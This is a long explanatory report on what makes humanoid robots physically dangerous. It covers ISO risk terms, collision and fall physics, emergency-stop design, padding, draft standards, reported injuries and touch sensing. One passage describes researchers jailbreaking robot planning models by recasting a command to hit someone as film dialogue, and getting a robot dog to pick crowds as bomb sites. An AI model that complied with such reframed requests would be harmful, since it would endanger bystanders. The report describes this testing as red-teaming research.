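# Which Robot Capabilities Raise Risk: Sensing, Dexterity, Autonomy and Self-Modelling in Humanoids

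## What makes a robot hazardous, and how that differs from looking alive

A humanoid robot has roughly the body plan of a person, with a torso, two arms, usually a head, and either two legs or a wheeled base. Designers choose that shape mostly so that the robot can use doors, stairs, shelves and tools made for people. Prather and Keller (2025) gathered data on more than 160 models from over 120 companies for a study group of the engineering association IEEE. Their report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, gives an average height of 163 cm and an average weight of 66 kg. A humanoid may also have sensitive skin, a moving face, skilled hands and a learned model of its own body. How alive these features make it look is a poor guide to how dangerous it is to someone standing next to it. For example, a stronger motor hidden in the elbow can break a person's wrist, which a moving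 face cannot do even though it draws more attention.

Humanoids are still at an early stage of use in late 2026. Prather and Keller reported in September 2025 that manufacturers were running pilots in factories, logistics centres and healthcare facilities. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, name Tesla, Figure, Sunday Robotics and 1X among the companies developing robots for places where people live and work. The household robot with a long record is the much simpler Roomba vacuum cleaner, with more than 50 million in private homes by their count. Athletic performance has advanced faster than deployment. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, reports that a humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 2026 in 50 minutes 26 seconds, compared with more than two and a half hours the year before. It ran in its own lane on a pre-mapped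 track, with a support crew behind it, so the time is weak evidence of how the same machine would perform in a crowded kitchen.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

Engineers who assess machines distinguish between several terms that people often use interchangeably. The definitions come from *Safety of machinery* (2010), or ISO 12100, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for machine designers. *Harm* is physical injury or damage to health. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines the severity of a possible harm with the probability that it occurs. *Exposure* means how often and for how long people are where a hazard can reach them, and a *hazardous event* is one that injures an exposed person.

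Take a humanoid of average size that unloads a dishwasher while a toddler plays on the floor. Its 66 kg are a hazard, because a body that stands on two legs can fall. The child is exposed for as long as she sits within falling distance. A slip on a wet tile would be the hazardous event and a crushed hand the harm. If the parents run the robot only after bedtime, the hazard stays exactly what it was, yet the risk to the child drops to almost nothing, because her exposure has. (ISO leaves pets and property out of its scope, so a robot that fell on the family dog would have done no harm in the standard's sense.)

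The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), whose text is identical to ISO's practical guide to risk assessment, divides the probability of harm into three parts: exposure, the probability of a hazardous event, and the technical and human possibilities of avoiding or limiting the harm. The guide advises assessors to consider a range of severities and use the one that gives the highest risk. Almost any hazard can kill, since even a small cut can turn septic, so an assessor who always assumes death will misjudge most machines. This advice suits humanoids well, because lethal scenarios are easy to imagine but their probabilities are hard to obtain. ISO also warns against presuming that a risk is low because few or no accidents have been recorded. So few humanoids work among the public that an accident-free record would be very little evidence of safety.

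ISO's draft revision, *Safety of machinery* (2026), was open for public comment until 14 September 2026. For now, the terms come from the 2010 edition.

### The working parts

*Actuators* are the motors and gears that move the joints. Nearly all the force a robot can exert on a person comes from its actuators or from gravity. *Sensors* include cameras, microphones, gauges that measure joint angles, instruments that measure tilt and, in some models, a touch-sensitive layer. *Low-level control* is the software that reads the joint and tilt sensors many times a second and adjusts the motors to keep the limbs on their intended path and the robot upright. A two-legged robot needs these adjustments the whole time it is standing.

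A *planner* sits above the low-level control and turns a request such as "clear the table" into a series of actions. In many new robots the planner is a robot foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that converts images and instructions into plans or movements. Barez writes as if such models had already replaced fixed code in the robots now entering homes and hospitals, but Prather and Keller sketch a scale of learning that leaves more room for mixtures of the two. At the bottom of the scale, a robot follows only pre-programmed rules. In the middle, a learned model plans while conventional control moves the body. At the top, one continuously learning system governs everything. Finally, a *network link* can carry software updates, sensor data, commands and sometimes the movements of a remote human operator.

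A request to fetch a mug passes down this chain from planner to motors, and the consequences of a fault depend on where it occurs. A failing knee makes the robot fall even when its plan is sound, whereas a fault in the planner leaves its balance intact, so it carries out the wrong action smoothly. The painted shell, voice and face are not part of the chain unless they contain sensors or motors, or change what people near the robot do.

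### The same robot with one thing taken away

To find what a capability adds to risk, hold the robot, the place and the task fixed, remove that capability, and look for a change in any of five things:

- the severity of the possible harm
- people's exposure
- the probability of a hazardous event
- the chance of avoiding or limiting harm
- the range of harmful acts that the robot could carry out at all

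This with-and-without comparison sorts robot capabilities using the elements of risk in ISO 12100 and its practical guide, though neither document sets it out as a procedure. It adds the range of harmful acts, which corresponds to an earlier step of an assessment, when engineers list every hazard they can find. That list is short and stable for a factory press, but when a general-purpose robot learns to open drawers, engineers have to add the contents of every drawer.

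Giving the dishwashing robot a stronger arm increases the severity of possible harm, because the arm can press harder and swing heavier things. It also makes harm harder to avoid, since an adult who could push a weak arm off a trapped hand may be unable to move a strong one. The range of harmful acts widens a little, because the robot can now lift and drop a cast-iron pot. Exposure need not change. The probability of a hazardous event does not clearly rise either, and a stronger arm might lose its grip on heavy dishes less often. Software can cap the strong arm at the force of the weak one, but the risk then depends on how reliable the cap is, which machinery standards grade in performance levels.

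Painting a friendly face on the robot's head, while leaving its arm unchanged, does not alter the severity of the harm it can do, the range of harmful acts it can perform, or how often it slips on wet tiles. Pagliarani and colleagues give an equation for a robot in contact with a person, in which the robot's inertia and internal forces balance the forces from its motors and from the contact, and it has no term for paint. The face may, however, change how people behave. Prather and Keller warn that a lifelike form encourages *overtrust*, meaning that people rely on a robot more than its reliability justifies, and Pagliarani and colleagues observe that an approachable look shapes expectations before the robot has shown what it can do. A child who takes the robot for a friend may sit closer to it and be slower to move away. Any added risk from the face therefore comes from greater exposure and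 slower avoidance, and it disappears if a fence keeps people out, whereas the strong arm is still just as dangerous to a technician who opens the gate.

The comparison can show whether a capability raises or lowers risk, but seldom by how much. This is normal in machine safety. ISO accepts that only a qualitative estimate is possible in many applications, and in its practical guide it does not expect different teams to agree in detail on similar machines. Two other limits are more particular to robots. First, some capabilities can't sensibly be removed. A two-legged robot without balance control would fall over, so the fair comparison is with a worse controller or a wheeled base. Second, holding the place fixed leaves out one of the largest effects a capability can have, which is to bring robots into new places. Today, robots with industrial speed and strength mostly work behind fences or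 among trained staff, but Prather and Keller expect humanoids to bring similar characteristics into spaces full of untrained people. Better hands might make each minute in a kitchen safer and still raise the total number of injuries by putting robots in a million more kitchens.

### Accident, misuse and the robot's own plan

Physical harm can come about by accident, through misuse by a person, or through a harmful action that the robot's own planning produces.

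In an accident, something breaks, slips or misreads its surroundings. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of risks from AI systems that act in the physical world, cites several reports that injuries rose at industrial sites after AI-controlled robots arrived. Injuries could have risen without the robots striking anyone, because automation also changes the pace and repetition of the work left to people, which Prather and Keller list as a separate cause of muscle and joint injuries.

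Misuse ranges from careless shortcuts to attacks. ISO requires designers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning unintended use that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. Deliberately using a robot to hurt people may fall well outside that definition. Barez and his colleagues tested how well the planning models protect against this kind of misuse. Using only text prompts, they found that the safety filters blocked a plain command to hit someone but allowed it when the researchers presented it as film dialogue. In one trial, they got a commercial robot dog to pick out crowds as the best places for a bomb. The tests show that the filters can fail, but not how often anyone would try this outside a laboratory, which a risk estimate also needs.

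A robot's planning can cause harm even when every part works and nobody intends it. In Barez's example of a robot pouring from a kettle, the tilt, the flow and the path of the water are the same whether it lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so no limit on force or speed would block only the harmful pour. In *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from GRASP Lab, the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, the engineer George Pappas says robots need "the judgment to recognize when a reasonable request becomes dangerous". Researchers use the term *semantic safety* for judging an action by what the objects, people and situation are, as well as by force and distance.

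Perlo and colleagues divide physical harm into purposeful and accidental, rather than treating planning as a separate route. They count misspecified goals and misaligned behaviour as accidental, along with hardware malfunctions. One of their examples is a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a sloping table. Their division is simpler, and it fits the everyday sense of an accident as something nobody intended. But planning belongs in its own category because the remedies differ. ISO defines a failure as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function, and notes that the definition does not apply to items that consist only of software. The robot with the milk has lost no ability, so more reliable motors would not stop it from putting the glass in the wrong place.

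The routes overlap. Barez's film script worked through the planner, but it still counts as misuse because a person wanted the harmful result. A stronger arm increases the risk from all three routes, while a planner that accepts any spoken request mainly increases the risk of misuse and bad plans.

### Harms other than injury

Bodily injury is only one of the four categories into which Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI.

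| Category | Kinds of harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Purposeful harm; accidental harm | An attacker gets a robot past its safety rules and makes it collide with people |
| Informational | Loss of privacy; misinformation | A home robot records people who never agreed to it |
| Economic | Loss of jobs; inequality; concentration of power | The rich buy fleets of robots while others have to rent them |
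| Social | Bias; unclear liability; lack of transparency and trust; unhealthy attachment; upheaval in how people live | An owner in love with a robot is distraught when its memory is reset |

The list mixes harms that have already happened with projected ones, and it does not rank them or include their frequency. It still shows why a with-and-without comparison has to specify the harm in question. ISO's definition covers the physical row and little else. Cameras and a network link may greatly increase the loss of privacy without adding any force to a blow. Perlo and colleagues point out that economic harm may grow when robots work too well. More skilful hands could break fewer dishes but displace more kitchen staff.

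### Sorting robots by what they can do

If risk depends on capability, place and task, then "humanoid" is a poor guide to it. The IEEE study group, led by Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International, reached much the same view while working on standards. MIT Technology Review, which saw the group's early findings before the full study appeared, reported that physical stability was the main safety problem. The full study also covers whether a humanoid must have two legs, a head, or sensors in the head. Because a strict definition excludes too many machines and a loose one includes every robot with any human trait, the group's chapter on classification leaves the term undefined and recommends sorting all robots by physical capability, behaviour and use. Prather and Keller still use the word throughout, and their summary proposes a further layer for traits peculiar to humanoids,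 such as resemblance to a person.

Each feature has a scale that starts at 0. On the mobility scale, a bolted-down arm is at level 0 and a robot that can take steps to keep its balance is at level 3. On the scale for contact with people, level 0 means complete separation and level 4 means contact with children, patients or elderly people. The dishwashing humanoid would score 3 for mobility and 4 for contact, while a welding arm in a cage would score 0 on both. These scores describe the two robots' risks better than the label "humanoid" does.

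However, the levels cannot simply be added up into a danger score, because most of them track how complex a robot is to control. The caged arm may well hit harder than the humanoid. On the emergency-stop scale, a higher level means less danger. At level 0 the robot just loses power, while at level 4 it always moves so that a collapse would not endanger anyone nearby.

One of the group's scales roughly separates looking alive from being able to do things. It sorts robots by the reason for their human form, from purely visual appeal, through influence on users' reactions, to acting in places built for people and reproducing human capabilities. A painted face belongs near the bottom and legs that climb stairs near the top. Some parts are harder to place. A moving head can be there for charm, but on another of the group's scales an active head is one of the features that let a robot interact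 physically with people.

These scales are all examples, and the group left the choice of scales to a follow-up committee on robot classification. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather describes the result of eighteen months' work as a roadmap for later standards.

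## Weight, strength and balance

When a robot strikes, squeezes or falls on someone, its body limits how severe the injury can be. The energy in the blow can only come from the robot's own movement, from motors that are still pushing, or from the height through which its weight drops. A software fault may release all of that energy at once, but it cannot increase the robot's weight or the maximum strength of its motors. This limit applies only to harm from the body itself, and not, for example, to a scald from a spilled kettle.

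### Impact and clamping

How much a push hurts depends partly on whether the person can move away. A robot arm that hits someone in the chest in the middle of a room knocks them backwards, and the contact ends within a fraction of a second. Engineers call this transient contact. If the person's back is against a wall, the arm keeps pressing, which engineers call clamping. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, allows twice as much force in a contact shorter than half a second as in a slow or lasting one. For the skull and face, the lower limit always applies.

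It is easier to control a robot's speed before a collision than the force during one, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a critical review of these limits, set out the conversion step by step. The robot becomes a single mass M moving at speed v. The part of the body that it hits becomes a second mass m, at rest, and the flesh between them becomes a spring of stiffness k. The spring slows the robot and pushes the person until both move at the same speed. At that instant the spring is at its shortest and the force on the flesh is at its peak. Conservation of momentum shows that the energy now in the spring is ½μv², where μ = Mm/(M + m) is the *reduced mass* of robot and person. A spring pushing back with force F holds an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two equal, with F at its permitted maximum,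 gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F/√(μk)

For the chest, the values usually quoted from ISO/TS 15066 are a force limit of 140 newtons for lasting contact, and so 280 for brief contact, and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. (A newton is about the weight of a small apple.) When 10 kg of robot arm hits 40 kg of torso, the reduced mass is 8 kg. The permitted speed is then 280/√(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 m/s, half an ordinary walking pace. As a check, the same values give roughly 0.8 m/s for a light research arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg, and the figures Zanella and colleagues computed for that arm imply 0.88 m/s.

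The formula also covers clamping. A pinned body part acts as if it were infinitely heavy, so the reduced mass equals the robot's own mass, and the lower force limit applies. The table also includes a humanoid that walks into someone with its whole body. ISO's rule of thumb estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of anything it carries, which gives 35 kg for a 70 kg robot carrying nothing. ISO wrote the rule for robot arms, so the whole-body rows are rough estimates.

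| Contact with the chest | Robot's effective mass | Reduced mass | Force limit | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, person free to recoil | 10 kg | 8 kg | 280 N | 0.63 m/s |
| Whole body, person free to recoil | 35 kg | 18.7 kg | 280 N | 0.41 m/s |
| Arm, person pinned | 10 kg | 10 kg | 140 N | 0.28 m/s |
| Whole body, person pinned | 35 kg | 35 kg | 140 N | 0.15 m/s |

If a person can recoil, extra robot weight lowers the permitted contact speed only up to a point. Even an infinitely heavy robot could touch the chest at 0.28 m/s, because the person's own mass then limits the peak force. The energy that the flesh does not absorb may still throw the person, and the model does not cover the landing. If the person is pinned, the permitted speed has no lower limit and halves with every fourfold increase in the robot's mass. A heavy humanoid is therefore most dangerous near walls,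 worktops and floors. Zanella and colleagues also criticise ISO/TS 15066 for lowering the force limit for lasting contact while keeping a formula that assumes the person can still move. The standard may therefore understate the risk of clamping, especially for the neck, hands and arms.

The part of the body that is hit matters even more. For the same light arm, averaged over many postures and directions, the review gives permitted speeds of 2.2 m/s for a brief contact with the hand, 1.5 m/s for the chest and 0.22 m/s for the face. A robot that cannot detect which part it is about to hit has to keep to the limit for the face. With ISO's simpler estimate of the arm's mass, that limit is 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if clamping is possible, which makes work very slow. Manufacturers therefore have both commercial and safety reasons to add better cameras and *electronic skin*, a sensor layer that detects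 where something touches the robot.

Permitted speed also depends on the shape of the part that makes contact. The tabulated force limits assume a contact patch of no more than one square centimetre, and permitted speed rises in direct proportion to the area. A rounded forearm that spreads the load over two square centimetres may move twice as fast, while a screwdriver in the robot's hand concentrates the load and lowers the permitted speed. ISO's 2025 revision of its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-2, takes account of this by applying the term "collaborative" only to an application, meaning a robot with its tool, task and surroundings, and no longer to a robot alone. The revision carries over the force and pressure limits unchanged.

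### What the limits rest on

The limits are based on pain thresholds from a small study, in which researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. The specification doubles these thresholds for brief contact, a step supported by separate biomechanical evidence. According to the specification, the data are limited and revision is expected. Newer experiments cited by Zanella and colleagues measure pain in actual impacts and distinguish the point where pain starts from the most that people can bear. Limits drawn from healthy adults are a poor guide for the people a household or hospital robot would meet, such as a five-year-old or a frail patient.

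Another approach measures injury instead, usually as the energy needed to break a bone. These figures vary less from person to person, since identifying a fracture doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But they come largely from post-mortem specimens, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide a lot of evidence about skull fractures and very little about bruises, sprains or cut lips. Energy alone can also be misleading, because a needle may draw blood where a foam ball delivering the same energy would not.

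Pain normally starts well before injury, so a robot that stays below the pain limit should injure hardly anyone in the group the researchers tested. But exceeding the limit does not reliably predict injury. A robot that exceeds it tenfold may cause a bruise or a fracture, and there is little good data on the wide range between those two outcomes, where most plausible household accidents would fall.

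Zanella and colleagues find further gaps in the model. It oversimplifies the robot and the person as two masses joined by a spring, and a real collision may involve several contacts at once. Prolonged contact, as when a robot helps to lift a patient, can strain joints and muscles without any collision, and current standards barely cover it. ISO's estimate of the robot's mass is usually too cautious, but in some postures the real mass is higher than the estimate, which makes the calculated speed unsafe.

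### When the robot falls

A stiff, uniform rod tipping over about its feet gives an estimate of how hard a humanoid falls. The centre of mass of a rod with mass M and height L drops from L/2 to the floor, which releases MgL/2 of energy, where g is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s². A robot of 70 kg and 1.7 m, slightly larger than the average that Prather and Keller found, releases about 584 joules. All of that energy goes into rotation, so the head end lands at √(3gL), or about 7 m/s (25 km/h).

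A robot of 35 kg and 1.3 m, roughly the size of the G1 from the Chinese company Unitree, releases 223 joules when it falls, and its head end lands at 6.2 m/s. It is half the weight of the larger robot and 40 cm shorter, which cuts the energy by 62% but the speed by only an eighth, because mass cancels out of the speed formula. The head end of a falling rod hits with an effective mass of a third of the rod's total, which is about 12 kg for the small robot and 23 kg for the large one.

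When a robot falls, a person's position matters as much as the robot's size. An adult standing close by may be hit by the large robot after it has tipped only 30 degrees, when its head end is moving at 2.6 m/s and it has released 78 joules. A toddler on the floor would be hit at nearly the full 7 m/s. That is over thirty times the speed the contact model permits for a light arm touching a face, although the model's limits are based on the onset of pain and cannot be used to predict the injury from an impact so far beyond its range. After the impact, the child also bears any of the robot's weight that the floor does not support. The large robot weighs 687 newtons, nearly five times the limit for sustained force on the chest.

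The rod model simplifies how a real robot falls. Real robots have knees and hips that fold, which lowers the body before it lands, and motors that may slow the fall or make it worse. Their weight is unevenly distributed, their feet slide, and an elbow may hit the ground before the head. Walking at 1 m/s adds another 35 joules of kinetic energy. The estimate also covers the energy of the whole fall, and the floor may absorb most of it. The estimate is more useful for comparing robots than for predicting an injury.

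### Why an emergency stop can cause a fall

Most machines become safe when someone cuts the power. A press halts and a robot arm's brakes close, with no further action needed. Engineers call immediate removal of power a Stop Category 0. A walking humanoid topples if its power is cut, because a two-legged robot is safe only while balanced, and balancing takes power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch the *fail-passive gap* in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

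A Siemens team built an ordinary industrial safety system around a Unitree G1 humanoid to find out how far established methods would work. The robot carried a one-inch cube between two stations in a partly enclosed cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, a row of light beams that detects anything crossing it, guarded the open side. When someone broke the beams or pressed the emergency button, a safety-rated controller sent a stop command to the robot by radio, and the robot's own software was supposed to bring it to a balanced halt.

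Established methods can grade the system only up to the point where the command leaves the controller, using *performance levels*, which rate how rarely a safety function fails dangerously. In the conventional Siemens emergency stop used for comparison, the last component is a pair of monitored switches that cut the power, with an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. In the humanoid, the last component is proprietary balancing software running on a standard computer without a safety rating, and nobody has a comparable figure for it. The paper therefore does not claim that the complete system meets any performance level.

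The team reports one set of trials, in which it broke the radio link in four ways, three times each, while the robot was moving. In all twelve trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and did not fall. This is encouraging, but twelve trials are too few to rule out a failure rate that no factory would accept. The team also planned trials in which someone crosses the light curtain or presses the button while the robot walks, picks up the cube or puts it down. It has not yet reported full results for those trials, or stopping distances at different speeds.

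The robot's stopping time also makes it hard to fit a light curtain in the cell. The paper puts the worst-case response to an intrusion at about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it the time the robot takes to halt. At the walking speed safety engineers assume, 1.6 m/s, a person could cover 1.76 metres in that time. The light curtain would have to stand at least that far from the robot's reach, which is more than the width of the cell, and further still if the robot is walking towards the person. The robot cannot simply brake faster, because too abrupt a halt may tip it over. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot also has to put that foot down before it can stand still.

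Some manufacturers try to make a stopped robot less likely to fall, or to make the fall smaller. In September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid that it designed to work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling gives it a broader base and less height to fall from, though Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes the movement as cowering. The founder of the German company Neura Robotics says in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story, that after a fault its 80 kg 4NE1 first tries to recover its balance and, if it cannot, collapses onto itself. Both designs aim to protect bystanders, but the evidence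 for them so far is a demonstration of Agility's robot and the founder's description of Neura's.

### Falling better, and falling softer

Most published research on falling aims to protect the robot. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 to detect when a fall had become unavoidable and then land with as little damage to itself as possible. A small neural network monitors the robot's tilt and joints and, in the version they tested most, detects an unavoidable fall about 0.4 seconds before impact. A second network then takes control of the motors. During training, the researchers penalised a knock to the head or hands 2,000 times as heavily as one to the torso, because those parts hold costly sensors and delicate mechanisms.

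In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the system reduced the peak force between robot and ground by 68% compared with leaving the walking software running. That is a weak baseline, because a robot that tries to keep walking as it falls lands badly. The reduction was 59% compared with letting the joints go slack but damped. On the real robot, impulse, which is force added up over time, was 22% lower than with the slack joints. The system works only on flat or nearly flat ground.

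The training included no bystanders. The robot learned to stretch out its arms, brace with its elbows and twist its waist through 180 degrees, and any of those movements could hit someone whom a limp robot would have missed. A lower force on the floor probably means a gentler landing on a person too, but nobody has shown this. The 0.4 seconds of warning might help more if the robot used that time to fall away from people, but it would have to detect them first, and this system does not use camera input.

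Padding may do more to protect both people and the robot. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) covered a 42 kg humanoid with a material that stays soft in normal use and stiffens within a millisecond of a hard impact. Motorcyclists wear similar pads. A 12 mm layer reduced the peak force from a 5 kg weight dropped from one metre by 87%. The bare robot broke after one or two hard falls, while the padded one survived more than thirty.

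The same team also measured what the robot did to its surroundings. Padding cut the peak pressure of a falling torso on the floor from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals, and that of a swinging arm on a punching bag from 19.4 to 8.0. The punching-bag test is closer to hitting a bystander than anything in the SafeFall study, though it did not measure the effect on a person. The remaining pressure is still high, at 800 newtons per square centimetre. In Zanella and colleagues' example, a foam ball stays below 50 and a needle exceeds 1,000. Padding spreads the load over more skin and more time but does not reduce the robot's weight, so a person underneath would still bear that weight.

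### The standard that does not exist yet

ISO is drafting a standard for such robots, starting with those in factories. ISO 25785-1 will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. The text is a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning that committee members have begun to comment on it. Work began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, an account by Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the drafting. The Journal's story reports that the expert panel expects to publish the standard by mid-2028.

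The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not apply in a kitchen, a hospital ward or a shopping centre. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. A later Part 2 is to cover fitting the robots into particular applications. For service robots, ISO has a revision of ISO 13482 in its approval phase, and that document does consider physical contact with people. ISO 18646-5, which ISO (2026) published in July, describes tests of how well legged robots walk. According to the standard, it is not intended for checking safety, and a robot could do well in the tests and still be dangerous when it falls.

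China may introduce mandatory national standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety. The industry ministry invited comments on the plans from 3 to 9 December 2026, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the Xinhua news agency by 周 and 张 (2026). The consultation concerned whether to draft the standards, so the force limits and stopping rules are still to be written.

### Blows so far

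Few cases of humanoids hurting people are publicly recorded, and most of the known blows happened during demonstrations and tests. In December 2025 a Unitree G1 kicked an engineer and caused him pain, according to OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), an entry in the international organisation's incident monitor. The robot was copying a person's movements in real time, so the kick was not an autonomous decision.

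In February 2026 another G1 struck a man in the nose while getting up after a fall, and he bled heavily. Eren Chen, who shared the footage, told Futurism that the robot had learned through trial and error to do whatever it takes to stand up. That is plausible, because a controller rewarded only for standing isn't trained to keep its feet off a bystander. But Chen says he works for a rival, Booster Robotics, and he was interpreting a video as an outsider. If he is right, the movement was a learned reflex with no plan behind it, and was not scripted or remotely controlled.

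The best-known case happened on 1 June 2026 at a tourist site in Xinjiang, where a humanoid kicked a boy in the abdomen during a show. The AI Incident Database, a public register, records that the robot was performing martial-arts moves close to children without clear barriers, and that it was probably a G1. The boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed. Show routines are usually stored sequences that somebody starts, but the cause of this kick remains unexplained. It could equally have been a slip, a remote command or a child stepping into range. The OECD's incident monitor listed a worse case at the end of August. *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) reports that a Unitree humanoid giving a martial-arts display at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. The family and the museum's operator reached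 a settlement. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary of press reports, so its details deserve some caution.

None of these blows required the robot to have intentions or a self-model. A robot can injure a child just by playing back a stored kick when the child is within reach. The contact model limits a light arm to about 0.2 m/s when it hits a face, and a martial-arts kick must be many times faster than that to impress an audience. A rope three metres from the stage would probably have prevented both injuries to children without any change to the robot.

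Between those two reports, manufacturers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of nobody whom a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed. Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier* dates the Journal's article to 4 July 2026. The statement may well have been true at the time if a bloody nose doesn't count as a serious injury, but the four lost teeth reported later are hard to call minor. The manufacturers also have robots to sell, and they are more likely to be unaware of injuries where nobody has to report them.

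The most specific claim about how hard a humanoid can hit comes from a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025. He alleges that impact tests on its Figure 02 robot produced forces many times above the pain threshold, and he estimated them at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that Figure fired him for raising such concerns. Figure says it fired him for poor performance and calls his allegations false. His estimate is physically plausible, since pain limits lie far below the force needed to cause a fracture, but outsiders cannot check it without the measured speed, contact area and test set-up.

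The injuries are also better evidence about light humanoids than about heavy ones. At least two of the four cases, and probably three, involved a G1, which weighs about as much as a ten-year-old child. According to Mint, some newer models approach 200 pounds (91 kg), and Agility's robots at one car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage. The record of bruises and lost teeth reflects the fact that, so far, the public has mostly encountered small robots while the strong ones have stayed behind barriers. A 91 kg robot 1.8 m tall would release about 800 joules in a fall by the rod estimate, more than three times as much as a G1.

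Strength is rising along with weight. Alliancy's *Robots humanoïdes*, a column from August 2026, reports that Agility plans a 40% higher payload of 23 kg for its Digit v5, with a reach of 2.2 metres and no traditional barriers between the robot and staff. ISO's rule of thumb counts a load in full but only half of the robot's own moving mass, so a 23 kg box adds as much to the effective mass in a collision as 46 kg of extra moving mass in the robot. A fully loaded robot would therefore have to approach people more slowly than an empty one, which would limit how quickly it could move boxes around a warehouse.

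## Sensing touch, force and heat

A robot arm without touch sensors can keep pressing on a trapped hand until someone switches it off. Cameras may not help, because the arm often blocks their view of the point of contact. Touch sensors can detect that contact, but they also let a robot hold a thin wire or roll a patient over in bed, so they give it more ways to harm people as well as help them. The protection and the added abilities both depend on how quickly a signal gets from the robot's surface to its motors.

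### Fingertips, skin and joints

Fingertip sensors cover a small area in great detail. Vision-based ones use a tiny camera to film the underside of a soft gel pad as objects dent it. *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a 2026 review of what robot learning could borrow from the nervous system, puts the resolution of these sensors at tens to hundreds of micrometres, finer than human skin. They also detect shear, the sideways force that builds before an object slips. But they take 30 to 60 images a second, so at the slower rate a touch can go unrecorded for up to 33 milliseconds (ms).

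Whole-body skin covers a large area but senses less detail. The cheapest type is piezoresistive, meaning its electrical resistance falls when something squeezes it. The review *Neuro Inspired Robotics* reports that this material is thin and suits large arrays, but that its readings drift with use and it measures only force at right angles to the surface. So it can detect a firm grip on a cup but not the first sideways drag as the cup starts to slide. The review gives its speed as tens of readings a second, though newer systems are faster. *ReflexArc* (2026) describes a full-body suit of this material for the Unitree G1 humanoid, in which each 16 by 8 cm patch has 128 sensing points, or *taxels*, and takes 300 readings a second.

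Wiring is a large part of the difficulty. Chen, Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Geometry-Scalable Whole-Body Touch for Humanoids*, argue that ordinary taxel arrays are hard to extend over large areas and to fit to the curves of each robot. They 3D-printed a continuous conductive layer instead. A touch changes the voltages at the edge of the layer, and software infers the point of contact from those voltages. On a curved prototype, the average error was 6 mm over 18 positions, which is accurate enough to tell a touch on the elbow from one on the forearm but too coarse for threading a needle. *Tactile-based Multimodal Fusion in Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes a similar method that uses conductive sponge to estimate force over large areas of a robot that works beside people.

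Torque sensors in the joints can detect contact without a sensing skin. The controller calculates the torque, or twisting force, that gravity and the planned movement should require, and treats any difference from the measured torque as contact. A few sensors can cover a whole limb this way, but they locate a touch poorly and can miss one close to the joint. A push of 10 newtons on the hand, 40 cm from the elbow, produces a torque of 4 newton-metres at the elbow. The same push 5 cm from the elbow produces only 0.5 newton-metres, which friction in the gears may hide. A force-torque sensor at the wrist measures the load on the hand precisely but does not detect contact with the forearm.

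### From contact to interpretation

*Large-scale iontronic skins with neural-hierarchical processing architecture* describes NI-skin, a dense electronic skin from the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen and the Beijing Institute of Technology. NI-skin is a good system for following a touch stage by stage. Li, Da and colleagues built it from a textured gel containing mobile ions. Pressure flattens the texture against the electrodes and raises the capacitance, the amount of charge that the pressed spot can store at a given voltage.

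The main array is a grid of 96 by 96 lines with a sensing point at each of the 9,216 crossings. The researchers' total of over 10,000 points presumably includes smaller patches. Most robotic skins read their points one after another, which would take 92 ms for this grid at 10 microseconds per point. NI-skin reads them in parallel. Its circuit sends a different electrical tone down each of the 96 lines in one direction, from 1 to 20 kilohertz in steps of 200 hertz. Each line in the other direction picks up a mixture of all 96 tones, and the strength of each tone gives the pressure where that line crosses the tone's source line.

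Most of the readout delay comes from separating the tones. The standard method, a Fourier transform, can resolve frequencies Δf apart only if it has a stretch of signal lasting

T = 1/Δf

Li and colleagues set Δf, the spacing between neighbouring tones, at 100 hertz. The circuit therefore has to collect signal for 10 ms, because a much shorter window would blur the tones together. The calculation takes another 0.6 ms, so the skin produces a complete pressure map every 10.6 ms, or about 94 a second.

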